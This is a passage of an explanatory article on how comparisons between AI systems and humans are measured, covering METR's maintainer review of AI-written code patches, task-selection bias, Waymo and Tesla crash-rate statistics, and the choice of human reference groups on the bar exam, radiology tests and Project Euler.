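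That study had no human baseline. METR's reviewers, who weren't the projects' maintainers, didn't do a blind review of human code under the same rule. If they would also have rejected much of the human code, "none" would be less damning.

METR (2026) fixed these problems in a larger study. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, and recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, or *patches*, from five models released in 2024 and 2025, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They weren't told which were which and applied the same standard to all of them.

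In a METR study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. The AI models' acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests. To account for the human rate, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50% of the human level. This reduced the average gap to 24 points. METR concluded that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

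The correction is itself uncertain. With 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't allow for that. Other parts of the design favoured one side:

- The human patches had already survived one review, often after the programmer had responded to comments. The AI had one attempt and no feedback.
- Maintainers might have recognized some of the old human patches.
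- METR asked the maintainers not to object if a patch came without new tests, which was generous to the AI.

METR warns against treating the result as an equal comparison or as a limit on what AI can do, since feedback or better instructions might fix many of the rejected patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do much better. A developer may still have to rewrite a patch that passes its tests. The study therefore helps explain why METR's 2025 trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models at the time could already pass the tests on 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems.

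Automated tests can also be unfair to AI. OpenAI points out that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change and may fail a correct patch that solves the problem differently. This was rare in METR's study, where maintainers reviewed AI patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

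### Tasks chosen because they are hard or easy

The original human patches score 100% on SWE-bench Verified's tests. Each problem is in the set only because someone solved it, and the tests come from that person's solution, so the score doesn't measure how well programmers do. The set excludes problems that programmers tried to fix and abandoned. A puzzle collection has the same bias if its designers drop every puzzle that people can't solve.

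Designers can also keep only the tasks that AI models fail. Suppose a model attempts 900 tasks. It always solves 300, never solves another 300, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, so it scores 50% overall. People also score 50%, but their successes are unrelated to the model's. If a designer runs the model once and keeps only the 450 tasks it fails, the new set contains the 300 it never solves and about 150 that it has a 50% chance of solving. On a second run, the model solves about 75 of the 450, or 17%, while people still score about 50%. This selection turns a tie into a human lead of about 33 points, although nobody's ability has changed.

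Asadi and colleagues' proposed solution to guessable questions is a real case of this kind of selection. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without seeing the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in each of three tests and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. On a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing randomly among the five options.

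A score below chance suggests that the filter removed questions that a model had guessed by luck as well as the guessable ones, and kept those whose wording led the models to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say the remaining questions are suitable only for comparing the three models with each other. A comparison with people would be biased, because nobody removed the questions that people could guess without the image.

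Selecting tasks that models fail is a sensible way to find out what they still can't do and to leave room for improvement, but a poor way to find out whether people are better overall. The effect of this selection also fades as new models appear. MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, excluded questions that text-only models could solve, but each of the three newer models in Asadi's study still answered 45% to 50% of the remaining questions correctly without seeing an image.

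The choice of cases can also put people at a disadvantage. Doctors are likely to do worse on a journal's puzzling cases than on their usual patients, so an AI system that does badly on different cases will look better by comparison. Brodeur and colleagues avoided this in their emergency experiment by choosing patients at random from those the hospital had admitted.

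## Crash rates: what counts as a crash, and per what distance

Reporting rules determine which collisions count toward a crash rate, and the rules for companies differ from those for private drivers.

### Who has to report a crash

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. The original order covered almost any physical contact. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Waymo calculates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches.

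Private drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than a set amount of damage, such as $1,000 in California and Texas or $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even those, often to avoid higher insurance premiums. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are missing from police records. A self-driving car company could lose its permission to operate if it hides a crash, so its records are more complete.

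In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for company crash reports to roughly the level that applies to drivers. This removes many trivial reports, but it doesn't account for the crashes that people don't report. Driverless cars also have expensive external sensors, so a light knock can cause enough damage to exceed the threshold when the same knock to an ordinary car would not.

Companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes that seemed serious enough for a police report, and Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, had 41. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts don't show which fleet crashed more often per mile.

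### Crashes and crashed vehicles

In 2022, American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, while people drove about 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

The second rate is comparable to a fleet's. A taxi company divides the number of its own vehicles that crash by the miles its whole fleet drove. It leaves out the other car in a collision and that car's miles. National mileage includes both cars' miles, so the national count has to include both cars.

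Waymo illustrates the error with two people who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with another car has the same record as either driver. An analyst who compares the robotaxi's one crash per 100 miles with the pair's one crash per 200 miles will wrongly conclude that the robotaxi crashes twice as often.

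This mistake can reverse a result. In the 2022 figures, human drivers have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so a fleet with 2.5 is safer. But the fleet looks more dangerous if its rate is compared with the human figure of 1.9 crashes per million miles. The mistake is easy to make because agencies' summaries often list crashes rather than crashed vehicles.

### The Insurance Institute's study

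In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published the most detailed independent comparison so far. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They then removed about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the incident was not really a crash (in one, the arm of a parking gate hit the car). They also excluded two reports with too little text to judge, which left 736 crashes.

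The three researchers read the company's account of each of the 736 crashes. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, 22% of the total, as police-reportable.

Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of the 159 police-reportable crashes, in about 50 million miles. For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues counted vehicles in police-reported crashes in the same urban areas over about 222 billion miles. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%).

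| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. With one crash instead of two, its rate would have been about half the human rate.

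San Francisco needs more explanation, because Waymo had driven 16 million miles there. Waymo (2025) says that Californian police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The Institute's figures fit this explanation, since injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix. Part of that difference comes from Arizona's lower damage threshold. The human figure for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, so the 35% lead probably understates the difference.

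The weakest part of the study is the judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report. Including the doubtful cases raised Waymo's crash rate. If the researchers had kept only the 25 Waymo crashes they felt sure about, its rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs that the police had been involved. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. Although they think this means their count is, if anything, too high, the percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.45 per million miles, still 64% below the human rate.

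### What happens if every report counts

Whether Waymo or human drivers have the lower crash rate depends on the sorting step. If, for example, 22% of the driverless Waymo reports were police-reportable, as in the whole sample, counting every report would give Waymo nearly 6 crashes per million miles (1.28 divided by 0.22), against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate would then be over 40% higher than the human rate instead of 68% lower.

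The real share for driverless Waymo cars was lower, at 17%, which makes the reversal larger. The study lists 372 such reports, or 7.4 per million miles, 83% more than the human rate.

That result compares every bump a company has to report with only the crashes people chose to report. If about half of all human crashes go unreported, the full human rate would be around 8 per million miles, again above Waymo's 7.4. Even this figure leaves out most scrapes that nobody would call a crash. The records of minor contacts are too poor to show who does better.

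### Waymo's own figures

Waymo avoids most of this problem by comparing only crashes with more serious outcomes. The figures below cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
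| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

The last column is an estimate of how many more crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Each row counts a Waymo car if anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, met the condition. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common than with human drivers, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less common.

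In 2025, Waymo stopped showing police-reported crashes on its public page, though the data can still be downloaded. This removed the category in which its lead would probably look smallest. But the change was also reasonable, because whether someone calls the police depends on local habits and the driver's worries about insurance, while an airbag deploys when the impact is hard enough, regardless of who is driving.

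None of these figures cover deaths alone. In the Institute's data, about 0.02 human-driven vehicles per million miles were in a police-reported crash that killed someone. At that rate, average drivers would have had roughly one such crash in the 50 million miles that Waymo drove. Waymo had none, which could easily be luck. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crash rates statistically.

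Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, takes this doubt further, calling Waymo's whole record "a drop in the bucket" next to the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. That argument works for deaths but not for injuries. The precision of a rate depends mostly on how many crashes the smaller group has had or could be expected to have, not on its share of all driving. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes and would have had over 1,000 at the human rate.

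### Correcting for missing human reports

The human injury rate of 3.77 per million miles includes an underreporting correction, based on NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Multiplying by 0.68 removes the correction, which lowers the human rate to about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 74%.

The 32% is uncertain, and estimates have changed over time. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, cites older studies which suggest that people never report 15% of injury crashes and that police databases omit reports of another 9%. The table shows how much the choice matters.

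| Injury crashes missing from police records | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 74% |
| 24% (older estimates) | 3.37 | 80% |
| 32% (Waymo's choice) | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

Waymo is ahead even if every human injury crash is on record, so correcting for unreported crashes can change only the size of its lead. Waymo also warns that a national estimate of underreporting may not fit each city.

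Waymo does not adjust the human rates of airbag deployments or serious injuries for unreported crashes. Some of these crashes probably do go unreported, although fewer than minor ones, so the true human rates are likely somewhat higher than the published ones, which would make Waymo's lead look smaller than it is.

### Adjusting for where the cars drive

Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, and taxis spend much of their time there. Comparing a taxi fleet's crash rate with the citywide average would therefore make the taxis look more dangerous than they are.

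Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so they average 3 overall. A driverless taxi service does three quarters of its driving downtown, where its customers are, and averages 4 crashes per million miles. Its crash rate is a third higher than people's. But people who split their driving the same way would average 5, so the taxis' crash rate is a fifth lower than people's for the same mix of driving.

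Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. It publishes the human crash counts, human mileage, and Waymo mileage for each area, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, because human mileage is available only as a yearly average. Crash rates are higher late at night. In the Institute's study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. This might mean that Waymo does more of its driving at night than people do. If so, the human rate in the comparison is too low, and Waymo's lead is larger than it looks.

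Road speed, by contrast, might favor Waymo. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, though the limit was missing for about a quarter of the human ones. If Waymo's cars use slower streets more often than human drivers do within each area, some of their advantage could come from the choice of route. Passengers would still benefit, but that part of the advantage wouldn't show that the car drives better on the same street. The adjustment also leaves drunk drivers and older cars in the human average.

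The Institute's study used neither the underreporting correction nor the location adjustment, and it still found 81% fewer injury crashes. It put the rate at 1.49 per million miles for human drivers and 0.28 for Waymo, both much lower than Waymo's own figures. The researchers left out minor incidents, such as those in which someone complained of pain but then left the scene.

A harsher test uses the figures less favourable to Waymo. It compares Waymo's own count, which includes every alleged injury, with the Institute's rates for human drivers, which include only injuries in police records. The years don't match exactly because the human rates stop in 2024.

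| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | People, according to Waymo | People, according to the Institute | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% or 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% or 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% or 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% or 63% |

Even in this deliberately unfair comparison, Waymo's injury crash rate is about half the human rate or less in all four cities. The size of the difference is much less certain, especially in San Francisco, where the two human rates differ by a factor of five.

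### Empty cars

A driverless taxi often travels empty, for instance on its way to a customer or a charging depot. Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* describes a February 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee in which Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety raised this issue. The group found that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved no passengers. Its president, Cathy Chase, argued that an empty car lowers the injury rate "by default", because there is nobody in it to hurt.

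Waymo accepts that part of the benefit comes from empty cars, but says its figures also count injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, so a fleet of empty cars could still have a high injury rate. It adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in crashes with airbag deployment is as large as the reduction in crashes with injuries.

In the Institute's data, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved empty cars. Only 6 of those 31 caused or might have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If the crashes of empty cars had been harmful as often as the others, the total number of harmful or potentially harmful crashes would have been about 29 instead of 21. Raising Waymo's injury rate in proportion takes it from 0.28 to about 0.39 per million miles and lowers the reduction from 81% to 74%. The counts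 are small, but they suggest that Chase is right about the direction of the bias and that it explains only a modest part of Waymo's lead.

Robotaxis also drive around empty, which adds traffic that a private car wouldn't. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's do. A rate per vehicle mile counts an empty mile the same as a mile with a passenger, so it doesn't measure the crash risk of moving one person across town. At 18% of the human injury rate, though, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

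The letter also said that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for people nationally. The first figure covers every crash the company reported, however minor, while the second covers crashes that people reported. Among the police-reportable crashes in the Institute's study, rear-end collisions made up 30% for Waymo and 31% for people. Shares are also a poor measure of safety, because if a fleet stopped having crashes at junctions, its share of rear-end crashes would rise even if it had no more of them per mile.

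### Autopilot and freeways

Most of Tesla's figures come from cars in which a person supervises the system and has to be ready to take over. They compare people who have the system switched on with people who don't, so they are about assisting drivers rather than replacing them.

Goodall studied Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021 on Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. According to those reports, cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

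Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. In a study of 25 Teslas, 93% of the miles driven on Autopilot were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of the miles driven by hand. Goodall treated roads with those limits as freeways. A national study that recorded 3,500 drivers found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

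Goodall used these numbers to estimate what each crash rate would be if both groups did 28% of their driving on freeways, as drivers in the national study did. In early 2021, Autopilot's rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If *f* is its rate on freeways and 2.01*f* its rate elsewhere, then

0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9

This gives an *f* of about 22.3. With the national mix of roads, the overall rate becomes

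0.28*f* + 0.72 × 2.01*f* ≈ 38.6

The same calculation barely changes the rate for manual driving, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers already had a nearly typical mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, it shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot has a higher crash rate than manual driving.

The remaining 10% is uncertain because the calculation assumes that the ratio of risk between road types is the same for Tesla drivers as for drivers in the national study, and because the freeway shares come from a small group of cars, many of them around Boston. Autopilot's average advantage would disappear if other roads were about 2.3 times as risky as freeways instead of 2.01 times, and it would grow if the ratio were somewhat below 2.01. The data are therefore not enough to show whether Autopilot made driving safer,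 but they do show that most of the advertised advantage came from the types of road it was used on.

Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners included few drivers under 25, who crash most often, and many between 50 and 70. If Tesla drivers had the same age mix as all American drivers, Tesla's crash rates would have been about 11% higher. The adjustment raises the rates both with and without Autopilot, so it affects comparisons with the general public but not those among Teslas.

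These results apply to old software, and Tesla has since changed its categories. In January 2022, the company revised its past reports to show only driving with and without Autopilot (Goodall, 2023, *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*).

### Tesla's current figures

Tesla now promotes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also works on city streets but still needs a driver's constant attention. In November 2025, the company reported 715 major collisions in about 3.6 billion miles with FSD in North America, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). That is one per 5.1 million miles, compared with one per 699,000 miles for the average American driver, which Tesla summarized as seven times fewer major collisions. By November 2026, the claim had grown to nine times fewer, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become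 Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026).

The choice of comparison group has a large effect. The manual driving figures below come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (February 2026), so they are slightly newer than the FSD figure.

| Drivers | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD | 5.1 million | 0.20 |
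| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety | 2.2 million | 0.45 |
| Teslas driven by hand, without active safety | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| U.S. average | 660,000 | 1.52 |

FSD has between seven and eight times fewer collisions than the average American driver, and a little over two times fewer than Teslas with active safety features. Most of the gap between FSD and the average driver exists because people driving modern Teslas without FSD also have fewer collisions than average.

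Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct one. Tesla's *Article 39* reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than with manual driving and active safety, depending on the type of road. Separating the road types answers much of the objection that Goodall's work raised about Autopilot. In Europe, EVwire (2026) reports no collisions in 26 million highway miles with FSD, compared with about nine expected over the same distance for Teslas driven manually with active safety.

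Drivers decide when to use FSD, though, and may switch it off in bad weather or before a difficult manoeuvre. Goodall noted that people often turned off Autopilot to change lanes or leave a freeway, both of which are riskier than staying in a lane. If FSD drivers do the same, the miles driven manually will be harder than the miles driven with FSD, even on the same type of road.

The comparison with the American average has more serious problems. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that Tesla compares crashes in its own cars in which an airbag deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many cars need towing after a crash too mild to set off an airbag, so the human rate includes milder crashes than Tesla's. The senators say federal data on airbag deployments would have allowed a closer match. They also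 object that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla.

Tesla says it chose the tow-away data because, of three federal sources, it was the closest match in severity and doesn't depend on whether anyone was hurt. It also points out that many crashes go unreported, which makes the national rate look too low. These points are reasonable, but they don't explain why Tesla didn't use the airbag data. According to Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*, a Reuters investigation found that Tesla's figures were inflated threefold. Dividing the seven-fold advantage of 2025 by three would leave FSD with a little less than half as many collisions, about the same as in the comparison with other Teslas.

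The senators also criticize how Tesla decides whether FSD was driving. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a hazard and the driver takes control ten seconds before the collision, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. With the longer window, a crash could count against FSD even if the driver caused it after taking control. Publishing results for both windows would show how much the choice affects the crash rate.

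Tesla's road mix is also changing. Motorhead reports that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between November 2025 and October 2026, while the distance between collisions fell. If city roads are about twice as risky as highways, the change in mix would raise the crash rate by only about 4%, so a larger drop in the distance between collisions would need another explanation. But a worsening trend doesn't support the claim in Motorhead's title that FSD is now less safe than people, because FSD's crash rate can rise and still be lower than the human rate.

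Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service, and mismatched definitions may have made its AI look worse. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average American driver, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate four times as high. But the robotaxi crashes come from reports to the regulator, while Tesla estimated the human figure by scaling up the national tow-away rate by the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own cars. The human figure also includes highway driving.

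A comparison between robotaxi fleets avoids some of these problems. Tesla's robotaxis had about 17.5 reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4, counting every report, under rules that for most of the period required companies to report smaller incidents too. This suggests that Tesla's robotaxis crashed more than twice as often per mile as Waymo's. However, the comparison covers different cities and years, and it rests on 14 crashes and a mileage that Fortune estimated because Tesla hadn't published it.

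## Which people stand for "humans"

Tesla's Full Self-Driving has a much bigger lead over the average American driver than over people who drive modern Teslas by hand. Only the reference population differs between the two comparisons.

"Human level" can refer to at least five thresholds, which suit different decisions.

| Reference population | Example | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | A patient with no medical training | Whether people who can't reach an expert should use the AI |
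| Average practitioner | A family doctor | Whether the AI could do routine work |
| Specialist | A radiologist | Whether to send a difficult scan to the AI instead |
| Best individual | The winner of a contest | Whether the AI can do something no person can |
| Team | A hospital department | Whether to hand over a whole service |

The thresholds don't always rise in this order. Four family doctors together may still be worse at reading scans than one radiologist.

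The best individual's score also depends on how many people take the test. Suppose equally skilled doctors each have a 50% chance of getting each of 50 cases right. On average, the best of four doctors will score about 57% and the best of fifty about 66%, purely through luck. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and use the 99th percentile of their human sample as their highest threshold instead.

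### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compares the reported score of 298 out of 400 with the scores of different groups of people.

OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. A draft paper by the researchers who tested GPT-4 mentioned that a chart from a recent exam put it near the 90th percentile. Martínez found a chart matching this description from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which was similar to the exam GPT-4 took. But many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat takers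 and 284 first-timers. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and 282 on a July one.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th percentile | not given | not given |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

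The paper gives the last overall percentile as 48th in its abstract and 45th in its table. Either way, GPT-4 went from beating nine in ten people to beating slightly fewer than half, with the same answers and score.

The last step, from all first-timers to those who passed, lowers the percentile of nearly anyone who passes. If a score beats a share *q* of first-timers and a share *f* of them fail, the score beats this share of those who pass:

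(*q* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

A candidate at the 62nd percentile of first-timers (*q* = 62%) would be at the 45th percentile of those who passed if 31% failed, and at the 48th if 27% failed. A candidate at the 90th percentile of first-timers would fall only to about the 86th.

The 90th percentile therefore poorly described how GPT-4 compared with test takers in general. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested the model rejected Martínez's lower figure. His estimates for first-timers assume that scores follow a bell curve, so the 45th or 48th percentile is better read as a rough tie with new lawyers than as a narrow defeat. GPT-4's weakness on the essays is much clearer, although Martínez also found problems with how the essays were graded.

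A licensing board would need only the pass mark, which GPT-4 cleared, and not these percentiles. A law firm would care most about the comparison with people who passed, but even those people were new graduates who had just spent months revising. Experienced lawyers don't retake the exam, so its results can't be used to compare GPT-4 with them. Martínez also points out that the exam covers general law rather than the law of any one state, and that lawyers' daily work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

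### Generalists and specialists in medicine

Microsoft's diagnosis system outperformed doctors who were generalists, as Revell's headline made clear. The cases were difficult ones that specialists would often handle. In primary care, generalists are the right comparison. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) scored physicians and AI systems from 0 to 100 on primary care cases. Claude Opus scored 90.3 for choosing tests, and the physicians scored 66.9. For initial treatment, the scores were 86.6 and 61.2. Even Gemini, the weakest of the five AI systems, scored slightly higher than the physicians on both.

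Specialists in their own field are harder to beat. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) gave 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans to four qualified radiologists, four radiologists in training and five general-purpose AI models. Each had to name the single most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

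| Who read the scans | Score |
|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| o3 | 23% |
| Grok 4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

Three months after those tests, an update titled *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%. That score could support the claim that AI had overtaken doctors who read scans or the claim that it was still far behind them, depending on which doctors it was compared with.

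The claim about trainees may be wrong, however. When Datta and colleagues break the first results down by type of scan, the trainees score 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. These scores can't average 45%, because all three are higher. Weighted by the number of scans, they average about 56%, which is higher than Gemini's 51%. The same calculation for GPT-5 reproduces its published 30%, so the problem seems to be in the human scores. The radiologists' average would also rise, from 83% to about 87%, but they are far ahead with either figure.

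The choice of scans may have helped the radiologists. Two radiologists picked the cases and included only conditions that both had seen in the previous five years. The scans were also meant to separate experts from novices, so the gap between radiologists and trainees is probably wider than in routine work. The models were general chatbots from 2025 rather than software built to read scans. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% only about three months after GPT-5 scored 30%, so a current model may be much closer to the radiologists.

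ReXVQA gave three trainees the label "expert", but trainees and radiologists shouldn't share that label, because their scores differ by about 30 to 40 points.

A specialist has to know when to ask for help. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the revised test, RadLE 2.0, also scores whether a model's confidence is justified and whether it identifies diagnoses it should leave to a human.

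Sometimes the human threshold is only an expectation. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems each attempted 32 unusual cases from real patients, and passed 47 of the 224 attempts, or 21%. The best systems passed eight cases each. The paper says a surgical trainee "is expected to handle" such material, but that isn't a measured human score. The radiology trainees got only about half marks on cases from ordinary practice and board exams, so surgical trainees might also do worse than their teachers expect. The AI systems did badly, but trainees would need to be tested on the same cases to show whether the systems did worse than people.

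### Single doctors and teams

A patient with a puzzling illness may see several doctors, and a scan may have more than one reader. For example, an AI system that replaced both readers in Swedish breast screening would have to match their combined performance.

Suppose three radiologists read a scan separately and accept a diagnosis when at least two of them name it. If each has a chance *p* of being right, independently of the others, the team is right with probability

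*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each member is right 83% of the time, as the radiologists were, the team is right about 92% of the time. An AI system that scored 88% would therefore outperform a typical radiologist but score lower than a team of three. If each member is right 45% of the time, the published figure for the trainees, the team is right only about 43% of the time, slightly less often than one trainee, because two of the three often fail to agree on the right answer.

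Like the earlier calculation for four generalists, this one leaves out shared mistakes and the benefit of discussion. A hospital can't calculate a team's score from its members' scores, so if it wants to know whether AI could replace the team, it has to test the team working as it normally does.

### Contractors and maintainers

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, which suggests that programmers' speed depends heavily on whether they know the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes.

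METR's time horizons rely mostly on people without that background. A 40-hour horizon in contractors' time would be 2.2 to 8 hours in maintainers' time at the same ratios. This conversion is only fair for work on an existing project. Many of METR's tasks are self-contained, so there is no maintainer with a head start.

The difference could help explain why METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra is so much longer than the one implied by OpenAI's results on its own research tasks. OpenAI's researchers know its code, and a task they would finish in two hours might take an outsider a day or more. If OpenAI estimated task lengths for its own staff, an hour in its estimates represents more work than an hour in METR's. The quality of the tests and the kinds of task also differ, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

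The right group to use depends on the purpose. A company choosing between an AI system and a freelancer should use contractors' times. A maintainer deciding whether to delegate a task should compare the AI with doing the task themselves. The difference between the groups helps explain how a model can look impressive beside contractors and still slow down experienced developers, as AI tools did in METR's 2025 trial.

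### The fastest solvers on Project Euler

Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that usually need a computer program to solve. It records how long each registered user takes to submit the right answer after a problem appears, and publishes the fastest times. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) uses these times and METR's method to calculate horizons for AI models on 50 problems.

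The main results use the geometric mean of the five fastest people's times for each problem. Other versions of the analysis use different numbers of people.

| Fastest solvers averaged | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 5 | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 20 | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
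| 50 | 107 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

GPT-5.4's horizon is 40 times as long with fifty human solvers as with one, although the model solved the same problems in both cases. The average human time per problem rises by a factor of only 12.5, from about 16 minutes to 3 hours 15 minutes. The horizon rises more because it depends on the hardest problems, where slower solvers probably fall furthest behind the fastest.

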